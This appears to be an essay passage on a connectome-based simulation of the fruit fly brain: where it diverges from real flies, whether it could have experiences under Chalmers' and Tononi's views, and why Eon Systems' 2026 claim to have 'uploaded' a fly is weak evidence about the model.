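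The failures show where the topologies differ. Activating a type of neuron called Phantom makes a real fly extend its proboscis but does nothing in the model. Shiu and colleagues suggest that Phantom inhibits another neuron, Scapula, which normally inhibits the feeding circuit. In the model every neuron is silent until something stimulates it, so Scapula is already silent and inhibiting it has no effect. Another type, Usnea, seems to work through neuropeptides, chemical messengers that the model leaves out. The model also leaves out the shapes of neurons, direct electrical connections between them, neurons that communicate without firing, and internal states such as hunger. Its synapse strengths never change, so it can't learn.

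The model therefore matches the fly only coarsely, in which neurons drive or suppress which others in a few circuits when the rest of the brain is quiet. It is not an isomorph of a fly at the finer grain that Chalmers requires, so even if flies have experiences, organisational invariance gives no reason to think that the model does. A better model would still face the objection from the single processor if it ran on the same hardware, where one thread now takes about five minutes to simulate a second of the fly's brain activity. On Tononi's theory, greater accuracy would make no difference to whether the model has experiences.

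Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that Shiu has joined, later connected the model to a model of the fly's visual system and to NeuroMechFly, a virtual fly body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that the combination produced several behaviours. The company announced in 2026 that it had "uploaded" a fly. But the system still uses the neurons of the 2024 model, with the same omissions, and the body adds inputs and outputs without adding anything to the processing between them.

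The virtual fly's lifelike movements are also weak evidence about its brain. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that NeuroMechFly had already behaved very similarly without a connectome. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, The Transmitter reports, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team posted a study of a "digital sphinx", in which a simulation of a nematode worm's nervous system controls a virtual fly's body. The worm has only 302 neurons, and nothing in its wiring evolved to move six legs, but training made the combination work. We would learn much more about whether the virtual fly and a real one share a topology if we switched off the same neuron in both and compared what each did next.
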